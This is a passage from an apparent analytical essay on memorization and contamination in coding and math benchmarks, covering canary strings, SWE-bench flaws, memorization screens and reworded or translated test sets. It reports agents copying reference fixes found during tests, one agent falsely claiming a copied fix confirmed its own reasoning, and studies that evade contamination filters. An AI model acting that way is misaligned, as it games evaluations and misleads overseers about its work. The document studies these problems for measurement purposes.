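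When token probabilities are available, Cooper and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with the probability that the model gives to the passage. They count the unseen passages that score at least as high and compute a p-value from that count, as Oren and colleagues did with shuffled versions of a benchmark file. If the tester claims memorization only when p is at most 0.001, no more than 0.1% of unseen passages will produce a false claim on average, provided the passages are comparable. At about this false-positive rate, 2.64% of seen 50-token passages passed the test after subtracting the expected false positives, compared with 1.06% of 10-token passages, even though the longer passages produced fewer exact matches.

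The probabilities also show how much a recitation test can miss. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1, with a recent book by the same author. The 70-billion-parameter model rated passages making up 68.5% of the older novel as more probable than anything original in the newer one. Yet only 12.3% of the older novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A tester who could only prompt the model for the text would therefore miss more than four fifths of what counted as memorized.

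### Asking models for SWE-bench fixes

A prompt can also reveal the text that the model is supposed to recall. Cooper and colleagues tested an automatic search for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. The search found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, so producing the Gretzky saying this way doesn't show that the model had memorized it.

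The same risk exists in the experiment that contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. It could also rewrite the instructions and supply the opening words of the other model's reply.

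After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI staff then reviewed the published strong examples. The second judge is important because GPT-5 could see the solution, and a capable model might work out the solution from a series of increasingly specific hints.

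In one published example, Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID of a task involving Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and a prompt about stopping the automatic conversion of a certain kind of array. The prompt asked for the file and function involved, the comment above the relevant code, and the code below it. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted the two-line comment and the four lines of code exactly.

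This is convincing evidence that the model had memorized part of Astropy. However, the fix deleted those lines, so Opus 4.5 could have learned everything it recited from any earlier public copy of Astropy, without ever seeing the fix. The prompt also revealed that the change removed a conversion with a comment above it, which would help a model that knew the file find the right lines. In an actual benchmark run, the agent can open the file and read those lines, so remembering them would mostly save it some searching.

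As described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix when given only the task ID. This is stronger evidence that a model had seen a fix, because the new username pattern was not in Django beforehand. The recall still wasn't perfect, as Gemini worded the issue's title slightly differently.

OpenAI published three selected transcripts but no overall rate. It reported that every model it tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which could mean five tasks or 400. With three models, 500 tasks and up to 15 turns each, the probe could have produced as many as 22,500 answers, and the published ones are among the most striking. Chen and colleagues' recall tests are more useful for estimating a rate, though they also lack a comparison with unseen tasks.

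OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete fix word for word. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't extract a solution from just any capable model. But fixes in SWE-bench Pro are larger and span several files, which makes them harder to guess and to recite. A fairer control would have GPT-5 question the models about recent bugs with equally short fixes.

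### Canary strings

Both kinds of test so far have to allow for guessing, but a canary string almost removes this problem. It is a unique random string that benchmark developers place in their files so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out of the training data. If a model recites the string, its training data must have included some text containing it.

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, popularized the idea. Its string is a long hexadecimal identifier, which its creators wanted to appear in the tasks and in discussions of them. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own strings so that existing filters would also catch them.

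An identifier of this type normally has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16^32, or about 3 × 10^38, combinations. A model that guessed a billion times at random would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of producing the right one. Unlike the ending of a math problem, the string can't be worked out from the text before it.

A tester still has to check that the model isn't looking up the string. When one tester asked Meta's chatbot for the BIG-bench string, it ran a web search. The tester then switched to a version of Llama 3.1 405B that seemed to have no tools, and that version gave the correct string on the third prompt.

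Reciting a canary string proves that a model trained on some text containing the string, but not that this text included any benchmark tasks. People also put canary strings in blog posts about AI evaluation and in research data that they want to keep out of training. A model could learn the BIG-bench string from such posts without seeing any BIG-bench tasks. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so a string that appears on many pages is probably easier to recite than any particular task.

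If a model doesn't recite the canary string, that is very weak evidence that it hasn't seen the benchmark. The developer may have removed the files with the string but kept copies of the tasks without it. The model may also have seen the string too rarely to recite it. Even capitalization in the question can matter. GPT-4o mini invented a string when the tester wrote "BIG-BENCH" but usually recognized the benchmark when the tester wrote "BIG-bench".

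Canary strings give SWE-bench especially limited protection because they can mark the benchmark's own files but not Django's public history, which contains the same fixes.

### Which models recite them

According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced canary strings, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later did too. The last two cases need different explanations because Google and Anthropic filter training data differently.

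Google does not remove documents just because they contain a canary, as its employee Dave Orr confirmed. Instead, it filters out text that contains benchmark questions. The post argues that this is weaker protection, because Google may not think of every benchmark and its filter could miss a model's written reasoning on a benchmark problem, or a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

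A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, arguing that Google's method is stronger because it looks for the questions themselves, whether or not someone attached a canary. The commenter said it should catch both the hummingbird discussion and the written reasoning, but would still use both methods.

Searching for both benchmark questions and canary strings seems right, because a question search can find a copied problem without a canary, and a canary search can find a solution that never quotes the problem. Neither would find a paraphrased solution on a page without a canary. The exchange contains no figures on how much benchmark text gets past either filter, so it doesn't show which is better.

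If Google's policy is to leave ordinary posts that contain canary strings in the training data, Gemini is likely to learn the string whether or not any benchmark tasks were also included. Its ability to recite the string would then be almost no evidence of contamination.

The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic's system card describes removing documents that contain the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. If the model recites the string anyway, some text must have escaped the filter, perhaps because of unusual formatting. That text may again have been an ordinary post.

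Anthropic used two other filters that can miss benchmark material. One removed documents with at least five exact matches of question and answer, so a page about a single problem would pass. The other removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. Changing one word in every 20 tokens would leave no such sequence intact, so a document reworded this way would also pass. Anthropic still found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data after filtering.

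These recitations all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Comparing a recited string with the developer's policy may be harder for newer models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists deduplication and classification among its data-cleaning methods, but it has no section on removing benchmarks, as the Opus 4.5 card does. For one math test, Anthropic avoided contamination by using questions from June 2026, the month after the model's knowledge cutoff.

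### A canary with a measured error rate

Reports of recited canaries usually come from someone asking a model for the string and recognizing the answer. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a fixed detection rule and measures how often it raises a false alarm. The benchmark's 48 public and 36 private cases test whether agents treat people differently by race or gender when screening job applicants, assessing loans or prioritizing patients.

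The canary has 28 characters. Morla and colleagues published it in the benchmark's repository and attached it to every private case, but not to the public ones. Their software first searches a submission for the exact string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then compares the canary with every stretch of 28 characters:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / 28.

A similarity of at least 0.85 raises a flag. This threshold allows up to four edits, so it also catches a model that reproduces the string with a small mistake.

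To measure false positives, they ran the rule on 528 strings that models had written without seeing the canary. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. With 528 strings, the true false positive rate for text of this kind could be as high as about 0.6%, but the large gap between 0.308 and 0.85 suggests the rate is far lower.

Morla and colleagues also estimate the chance of producing the exact string at random as 16^−28, or about 2 in 10^34. This estimate is too low for a model that knows how people write canaries. The first 22 characters consist of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, so only the last six are hard to guess. A model that guessed the first part would get the whole string right about once in 17 million tries. But the looser rule needs only two of the last six characters to be right, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.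 If someone asks a model for the canary directly, only an exact match should count.

The private cases are meant to reveal leaks. If a model recites the canary even though its developers never had access to the repository, Morla and colleagues would conclude that private cases had leaked. In practice, it is difficult to establish that no copy of a public repository entered a model's training data. Separate canaries for the repository and the private cases would make it much easier to tell which source a recited canary came from.

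The public cases have no canary because Morla and colleagues used them as clean text for measuring false positives. A developer who removed text containing the string would therefore miss any copies of these cases posted elsewhere. The check on submissions is also unlikely to catch much, since the agents return only a decision and a score, with no free text in which to recite anything. Morla and colleagues describe the canary as a tripwire, not a test for contamination, which seems fair.

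### From having seen a task to using the memory

Even when a model can recite a task, a transcript rarely shows whether it succeeded on a particular attempt because of that memory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a transcript that comes close to showing this.

The task, from the 2025 AIME, is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of the reduced fraction. Opus 4.5 counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model gave their sum as 237, which is the correct answer to the problem.

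Anthropic regards this as a sign of memorization, and the AIME material it found in the training data supports that view. But Opus 4.5 could also have reduced the correct fraction silently while writing out the wrong one. The count before the mistaken subtraction was right, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, whose numerator and denominator add up to 237. The tests without written reasoning showed that the model can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down. Recall still seems more likely, because 237 directly contradicts the sum beside it, but the transcript fits both explanations.

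An evaluator would expect a model to solve more of the tasks it can recite even if it never used its memory, because short fixes are easier to recite and also tend to be easier to work out. A higher success rate on recited tasks is therefore not enough to show that the model solved them from memory.

If a score is high enough, recitation can explain only part of it. Claude Opus 5 solved 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified. If it could recite concrete parts of the patch or tests for 18% of the tasks, the stricter figure from the recall tests on older models, then it solved at least 78% of all the tasks without being able to recite anything that specific. Some of those successes could still depend on memories that the recall test missed, and some of the tasks in the 18% are probably bugs that Opus 5 could have fixed anyway.

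## Solutions containing details the task did not give

A model's solution can also reveal what it remembers. If a passing patch contains a name, value or comment that the model couldn't have derived from the issue or the repository, the model must have guessed it, looked it up or remembered it. Evaluators can find such details by comparing the patch with the reference solution.

Some of these details decide whether the patch passes. If the hidden tests call a new function by a name that the issue never mentions, a model that doesn't use that name will fail, however good its repair is. Other details, such as a copied comment, don't affect the test results. They can be excellent evidence that the model memorized the fix, but it might have passed without memorizing it.

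### Tests that reject correct repairs

Developers usually write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can fail a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI looked for such tests in the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests accept only one way of implementing the fix. In 26, they check features the task description leaves out, and the remaining seven have other flaws. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

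If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Less than two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have memorized details of the fixes or guessed them correctly. The reviewers may also have overestimated how hard some tasks were. OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 failed at least some of the time, so o3 may have solved a few of the "almost impossible" ones.

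On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these flaws and the results of its probing experiment. The flaws alone are a good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare the strongest models. Once a model solves nearly all the fair tasks, it can improve its score only by solving the flawed ones, where remembering the original fix helps a great deal. OpenAI also reported evidence that models succeed more often on tasks they have seen, but it didn't publish success rates for seen and unseen tasks.

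### Names a model could guess

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complains that pylint's diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the user's report. A programmer who repairs the diagrams but gives the function a different name fails the tests with an import error.

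A model could still guess the name get_annotation. "Annotation" is the usual Python term for a type hint, and the name matches the style of get_visibility, a function in the same file. The model would also have to put the function in the right file and make it return what the tests expect. The tests also import infer_node from that file, and if the fix introduced that function too, the model would have to guess both names.

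How strongly a pass suggests memorization depends on how often a model that doesn't remember the task would guess the right name. Suppose again that a model passes 90% of the tasks it remembers and that the prior probability of memorization is 20%. A pass raises that probability to 82% if the guessing rate is 5%, but only to 43% if the rate is 30%. If all 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82 flawed ones, it passed 38% of the flawed tasks, which would be very unlikely without memorization at a guessing rate of 5% but not at 30%. OpenAI did not measure the guessing rate, which would have required equally vague tasks that the model could not have seen.

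A model can often work out missing behavior more easily than a missing name. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function that finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. The developers fixed three problems with this function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the SWE-bench task describes only one. Models often fixed only that one and failed. Because the function's correct results are mathematically determined, a thorough programmer could find the other two problems by testing it on various inputs. Passing this task is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than using an arbitrary name that appears nowhere in the repository.

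### Knowledge from release notes

The tests for another Django task require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was perhaps added in Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it was given might be older, so it would add the parameter itself. Django added the parameter in 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had learned information from Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

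Even if the model had never seen the patch or the benchmark, it was remembering part of the solution, because the release notes entry on edit_only is a short description of this fix. Anyone who has worked with Django 4.1 may know about the parameter as general knowledge, but it didn't exist when the issue was open, and a developer fixing the issue would have had to invent the name.

Knowing where Django keeps its field definitions helps a model fix new bugs, but knowing the name edit_only hardly helps, because the model can't use it to predict what Django's developers will call their next parameter. The name is useful to people who write websites with Django, but on this benchmark it mostly helps with the one task whose tests require it.

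GPT-5.2 still had to write the code behind the parameter, so its success needed both memory and skill. Without remembering the name, it would probably have failed, because it would have had to choose the same name by chance. The edit_only case is therefore better evidence that memory decided the outcome than a recited patch for a task the model could have solved anyway.

### Copied comments and spelling mistakes

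Details that the tests don't check can be even harder to explain as guesses. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes an audit of agents on security-related coding tasks from open-source projects. Some patches contained comments hundreds of characters long that matched the original fix word for word. Others included the catalog number of a vulnerability that the task didn't name, or repeated a typing error by the original developer. A good programmer might write the same algorithm independently, but would be unlikely to make the same typing error.

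The auditors confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered an existing fix and attributed 137 of them to recall from training. After corrections, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fell from 80.7% to 73.7% for working code and from 23.5% to 14.5% for secure code, though part of the change came from better grading of the security tests.

The amount of copied text also varies with the test conditions. Endor Labs, the security company behind the audit, confirmed 38 cases among 200 tasks when Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, nearly all of them recall. It confirmed 29 when the same model ran in the coding tool Cursor, 28 of them recall. The model's memory was the same in both runs, so in Cursor the model either relied on its memory less often or left fewer traces of it. Counting copied details in a single run will therefore underestimate how much a model remembers.

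Newer models may leave fewer such traces. Compagna (2026) counted 17 cases for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 40 for Fable 5 and 38 for Claude Opus 5, and most of the 17 involved partial recall instead of copying. Fable 5.1 also had the highest scores. The count doesn't show whether it relied more on its own work or was better at putting remembered fixes into its own words.

### Anthropic's screen for Claude Mythos Preview

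Anthropic examined both code and comments to check how much memorization had contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's scores. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the reference solution and gave it a memorization probability between 0 and 1. It looked for distinctive comments and for code that matched the reference exactly even though other approaches were possible. Anthropic instructed it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce under the same constraints, which should keep easily guessed fixes, such as the Django login check, from being rated as likely memorized. A simpler rule also flagged patches that shared long stretches of comment text with the reference.

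Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. If any attempt by any model looked memorized, Anthropic removed the task for all three models and recalculated the scores. It repeated this for every possible threshold, from very strict to no filter. At a threshold of 0.7, the checks removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

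| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead before screening | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

In the system card, Anthropic nevertheless acknowledges a sign of memorization in these results. As Anthropic loosened the filter and restored flagged tasks, the older models' success rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Mythos Preview may therefore have memorized some harder tasks that the older models couldn't solve. The effect on those tasks could be large. If the filter removed 10% of SWE-bench Verified and Mythos Preview's lead there shrank by the full 3.5 points, its lead on the removed tasks would have been about 45 points.

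The removed tasks could show an unusually large lead even if no model had memorized anything. A patch that closely resembles the reference solution is likely to be correct, so screening for resemblance will tend to flag tasks that at least one model solved. A stronger model will have solved more of the hard ones. Some of the 3.5 points may come from tasks that Mythos Preview solved without memorization.

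In one flagged case, the model worked out, built and tested a solution, and only then reproduced the reference solution's helper functions exactly, which is good evidence that it remembered them. But if its first version already worked, the model would have passed without remembering the reference solution, and removing the task would discard a success that didn't depend on memorization.

### Can a stable lead come from memory alone?

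Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, partly because the lead persisted at every threshold. In *anthropic-error*, kmdupr33 challenges this reasoning by simulating a case in which a lead persists even though it comes entirely from memorization.

The simulation has 500 tasks. The older model has an 80% chance of solving each one, and each of its answers gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. The newer model has the same results and scores, except that it also solves about half of the tasks the older one failed. These extra successes represent memorized answers, so the program raises their scores by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, with the resulting scores capped at 0.9. The newer model solves about 90% of the tasks, and all of its improvement over the older one comes from memorization.

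The program then filters each model's tasks by that model's own scores. When the filter removes a memorized success from the newer model's results, the task still counts as a failure for the older model. The lead therefore stays at 9 to 10 points even when the filter has removed most of the memorized answers.

However, Anthropic's description says that it removed a flagged task for every model. Under that rule, the same simulation gives a very different result, as the expected values show:

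| Highest score allowed | Lead if each model has its own filter | Lead if all models share one filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

With a shared filter, a lead from memorization nearly disappears at strict thresholds if the detector scores memorized answers noticeably higher. The simulation therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's screen as the company describes it.

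If a detector misses most memorized answers, a lead that comes entirely from memorization could survive filtering. Suppose memorization accounted for all of Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, or about 65 tasks. If the detector caught 30% of these tasks and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, filtering would remove 11% of the benchmark and reduce the lead to 10.3 points. Both figures fit what Anthropic reported. Trying other thresholds would not reveal the problem if the detector gave all the missed answers low scores.

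The auditor could plausibly miss memorized solutions because it checks for copied text. A model that has memorized only which function to change, or the idea behind the fix, can write code that differs from the original. The auditor is also a Claude model and may have learned the same fixes in training. It might therefore treat a memorized solution as the obvious one and discount the overlap, although Anthropic's results don't show whether this happened.

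Knowing the detector's error rates would settle much of this disagreement. If it caught 90% of memorized answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, a lead that came entirely from memorization would fall from 13.1 points to about 1.5. A lead of 9.6 points or more after screening would then rule out memorization as the whole explanation. If the detector caught only 30%, screening could hardly distinguish a memorized lead from a real one.

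Anthropic could measure false positives by running the auditor on patches for bugs that developers fixed after the model's training cutoff, since every flag there would be a mistake. It could measure false negatives by training a copy of a model on the solutions to a random half of a set of new tasks and counting how many of the resulting successes the auditor missed. The solutions would have to appear in the copy's training data about as often as a typical public fix appears in a model's training data, since repetition makes memorization easier to detect.

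Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that are in no model's training data. This argument doesn't depend on the detector, and it is better than the screen because a model can't remember solutions it has never seen. But the card doesn't give the internal scores alongside the argument, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains were as large as on SWE-bench. For a benchmark about reading charts, Anthropic instead checked for contamination by altering the questions.

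### Screening in later system cards

Later models have come with less information about memorization in SWE-bench. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports 95% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the screening. It gives no new figures for how many tasks the screen removed or how removing them affected the lead. It also describes public leakage of SWE-bench Pro solutions as reduced, whereas the earlier card said there was none.

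Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 no longer lists SWE-bench Verified, and its section on the other SWE-bench versions doesn't mention a memorization screen. The card adds DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5.1 solved 67.4% of them on average. Some of its attempts failed because the hidden tests, often written for a single reference solution, rejected solutions that Anthropic considered equally good or better.

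New tasks whose tests require unstated details could supply the missing guessing rate. A model that can't have seen a solution but passes such a test must have worked out or guessed the detail. An evaluator could count how often this happens on DeepSWE and use the result to judge successes like the 31 by GPT-5.2.

### Overlap when there are few ways to write the code

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used a simpler screen without an AI auditor. Their benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, and 90 tasks that ask for new tests. They took the lines that each passing patch added and compared them with the lines that the reference solution added:

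Jaccard similarity = number of lines in both patches / number of lines in at least one of them.

A model that copied the whole reference would score 1. On refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the agents had written their solutions independently, though they noted that this doesn't rule out memorization.

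The refactoring patches overlap more than Raghavendra and colleagues say. They interpret the scores to mean that the patches share a third to a half of their lines, but for patches of equal length, a score of 0.35 means that about half of the lines match, and a score of 0.51 means that about two thirds do. For example, if two patches of 100 distinct lines each have 68 lines in common, they contain 132 distinct lines between them, so their similarity is 68/132, or about 0.51.

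Even that much overlap may arise without memorization. Refactoring often moves existing code to a new place, so two programmers will add many of the same lines. The instructions for 64% of these tasks also specify the new code's interface. Programmers have much more freedom when writing tests, because they can choose different names, examples and layouts. This difference probably explains most of the large gap between the two kinds of task. A similarity of 0.5 could therefore be normal for refactoring but highly suspicious for a set of tests.

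Averages can also hide copying. An average overlap of 0.51 could mean that most patches scored around 0.5, or that half were nearly identical to the reference and the rest shared almost nothing with it. A comparison with new refactoring tasks would show how much overlap to expect without copying, and a list of the most similar patches would show whether any deserved a closer look.

### Answers found during the test

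A patch can contain unstated details because the agent found the reference solution while working. In one of Compagna's examples, the task was to repair Mako, a library for generating web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of Mako in the project's folders, printed the repaired function and copied it character for character, including a comment with an issue number. The agent wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had already reasoned out, but its trajectory contained no earlier draft. Someone who compared only the patches would have attributed the comment to training.

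OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it had problems with both unstated details and lookups. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

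Some of these flaws make tasks easier because the tests check too little. Engineers named this problem most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Excluding those tasks, they found flaws that could make a correct solution fail in about a quarter of the benchmark. If nobody could pass the tasks in that quarter fairly, fair scores could not exceed about 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Lookups may explain part of the excess, since blocking them lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points in Jain's test.

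In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark and tried to block every way of finding the answer. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Their "locked protocol" blocks all network traffic except the connection to the model and removes the fix from the project's stored history. It also tests each patch on a fresh copy of the repository, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the software around the code.

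With network access, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so in many cases it had copied a solution it could pass without. The other 114 successes apparently depended on copying, though some may have changed by chance between runs. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, so chance seems to account for a small part of the effect.

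Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the 237 remaining successes could come from skill or memory, because the fixes are older than the models and the protocol can prevent only retrieval during the test. The same uncertainty applies to the 99.4% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the repaired benchmark.

The repairs provide some evidence against detailed recall. In 141 of the original tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state. One of these tasks is to scan the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test requires the name "Sample", but two agent setups that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, and a model that remembered that solution could have done the same without being told. Once the engineers added the requirement to the instructions, all five systems in the comparison solved the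 task.

Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every setup had failed 18 before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 afterward. These agents had the skill to do the work but apparently didn't remember the missing detail. The sample probably understates how often models remember such details, because the researchers found some of the defects by examining failed runs. An agent that remembered a detail would have passed and drawn less attention to the defect.

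## Rephrased and altered benchmarks

An evaluator can also test a model on both a benchmark's original tasks and altered versions of them. The evaluator then treats any drop in score on the altered tasks as the effect of memorization.

In the earlier worked example, an alteration that made memory useless and changed nothing else would lower the weak model's score by 16 points and the strong model's by 2, although both remembered 200 tasks. So even an ideal alteration would show only how much of the score to discount, which is often what an evaluator wants to know, and not how many tasks the model remembered. Real alterations can also make the tasks harder or leave the memory partly useful.

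### Four kinds of alteration

One question in GSM8K, the collection of grade-school math problems, is about a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2 = $18 per day. An evaluator could alter this question in four ways:

| Alteration | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The ducks "produce" 16 eggs and Janet "consumes" three | $18 |
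| Translation | The same question in Arabic | $18 |
| Perturbation | The ducks lay 20 eggs, Janet eats five, bakes with six and charges $3 | $27 |
| New task in the same style | Lee buys six shares at $40 and wants to make $24 in total. What price per share does he need? | $44 |

Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, so a model that recognizes the question can still answer from memory. Rewording therefore only tests whether the model depends on the exact text. Translation has the same limit, and the score may also fall because the model reads the other language less well.

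Perturbing a question makes the remembered answer wrong, although remembering the method (subtract, then multiply) still helps. If the model answers $18 to the question about 20 eggs, it has probably recalled the answer to the original question, because few natural mistakes lead to that number. Counting such mistakes would give better evidence of memorization than the drop in score alone.

When evaluators write new tasks, a model cannot rely on remembering the questions or the answers. The evaluators then have to show that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

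### Training on reworded questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark questions until a standard contamination filter no longer matched them with the originals. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for example, looked for 50 identical characters. The researchers then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals to see whether memorizing a question in one wording helps a model answer it in another.

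| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

On HumanEval, the small model beat GPT-4's score of 67.0%. Translating the solutions into C before training weakened the effect, and CodeLlama then reached only 48.2%.

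The models went through the MMLU questions 16 times, so the gains are probably much larger than ordinary contamination would produce. But if training on a reworded question helps with the original, training on the original should also help with a reworded question. A model could therefore have memorized a benchmark and still score almost as well on a reworded version. This may be one reason disguising the competition descriptions in MLE-bench made so little difference.

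Reworded benchmark questions also occur in real training data. Yang and colleagues searched for passages similar in meaning to benchmark questions and had GPT-4 judge whether they matched. In parts of two public training collections, they found matches for 8% to 18% of HumanEval. They also found many matches in a dataset that GPT-3.5 had written, so a developer can contaminate a model without copying a benchmark.

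Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tried something similar with Arabic. They trained four small models on ordinary English questions plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test questions. The models then took the test in English:

| Model | No translated test questions | All translated test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
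| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

A newer version of Min-K% did not detect the exposure when applied to the English questions. Its AUC stayed between 0.33 and 0.44, no better than guessing.

The gains may not come only from the test questions, because the models that saw more Arabic also had more training overall. Gemma started below the 25% that random guessing gives on four-option questions, so it may just have learned to answer in the expected format. On a second benchmark, where a supplied text contains the answer, three of the four models improved by 11 to 24 points. Remembering the question should help less there, so the extra training probably explains much of that gain and perhaps some of the gain on MMLU. Training another copy on the same amount of Arabic text about other questions would have separated the two effects.

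Abbas and colleagues also proposed a new way to detect contamination by checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French even after the evaluator shuffles the options. Gemma's agreement across languages rose from 27% to 85%. But it answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so it can't have been recalling the right answers. It probably chose the same letter most of the time, whatever the question.

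### Gaps after rewording

Some evaluators treat a lower score on reworded questions as evidence of memorization. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. The average score fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 77.1% to 63.5%, but GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o may do better on its own wording, or it may have changed some questions in ways that suited its answers. Either would make the comparison unfair to the other models.

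In another version, GPT-4o replaced names with descriptions, so a question about Abraham Lincoln might refer to the sixteenth American president instead. The average fell to 54.5%. This version would be harder even for someone who had never seen the original, because the reader first has to work out who or what the question is about. The paper also reports the drop inconsistently, as an average of 7.0 points across models but 11.5 points across subjects, although both should cover the same answers. Without a test on questions the models couldn't have seen, a gap of this size is weak evidence of memorization.

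### New problems in the same style

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that they had people write in the same style without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

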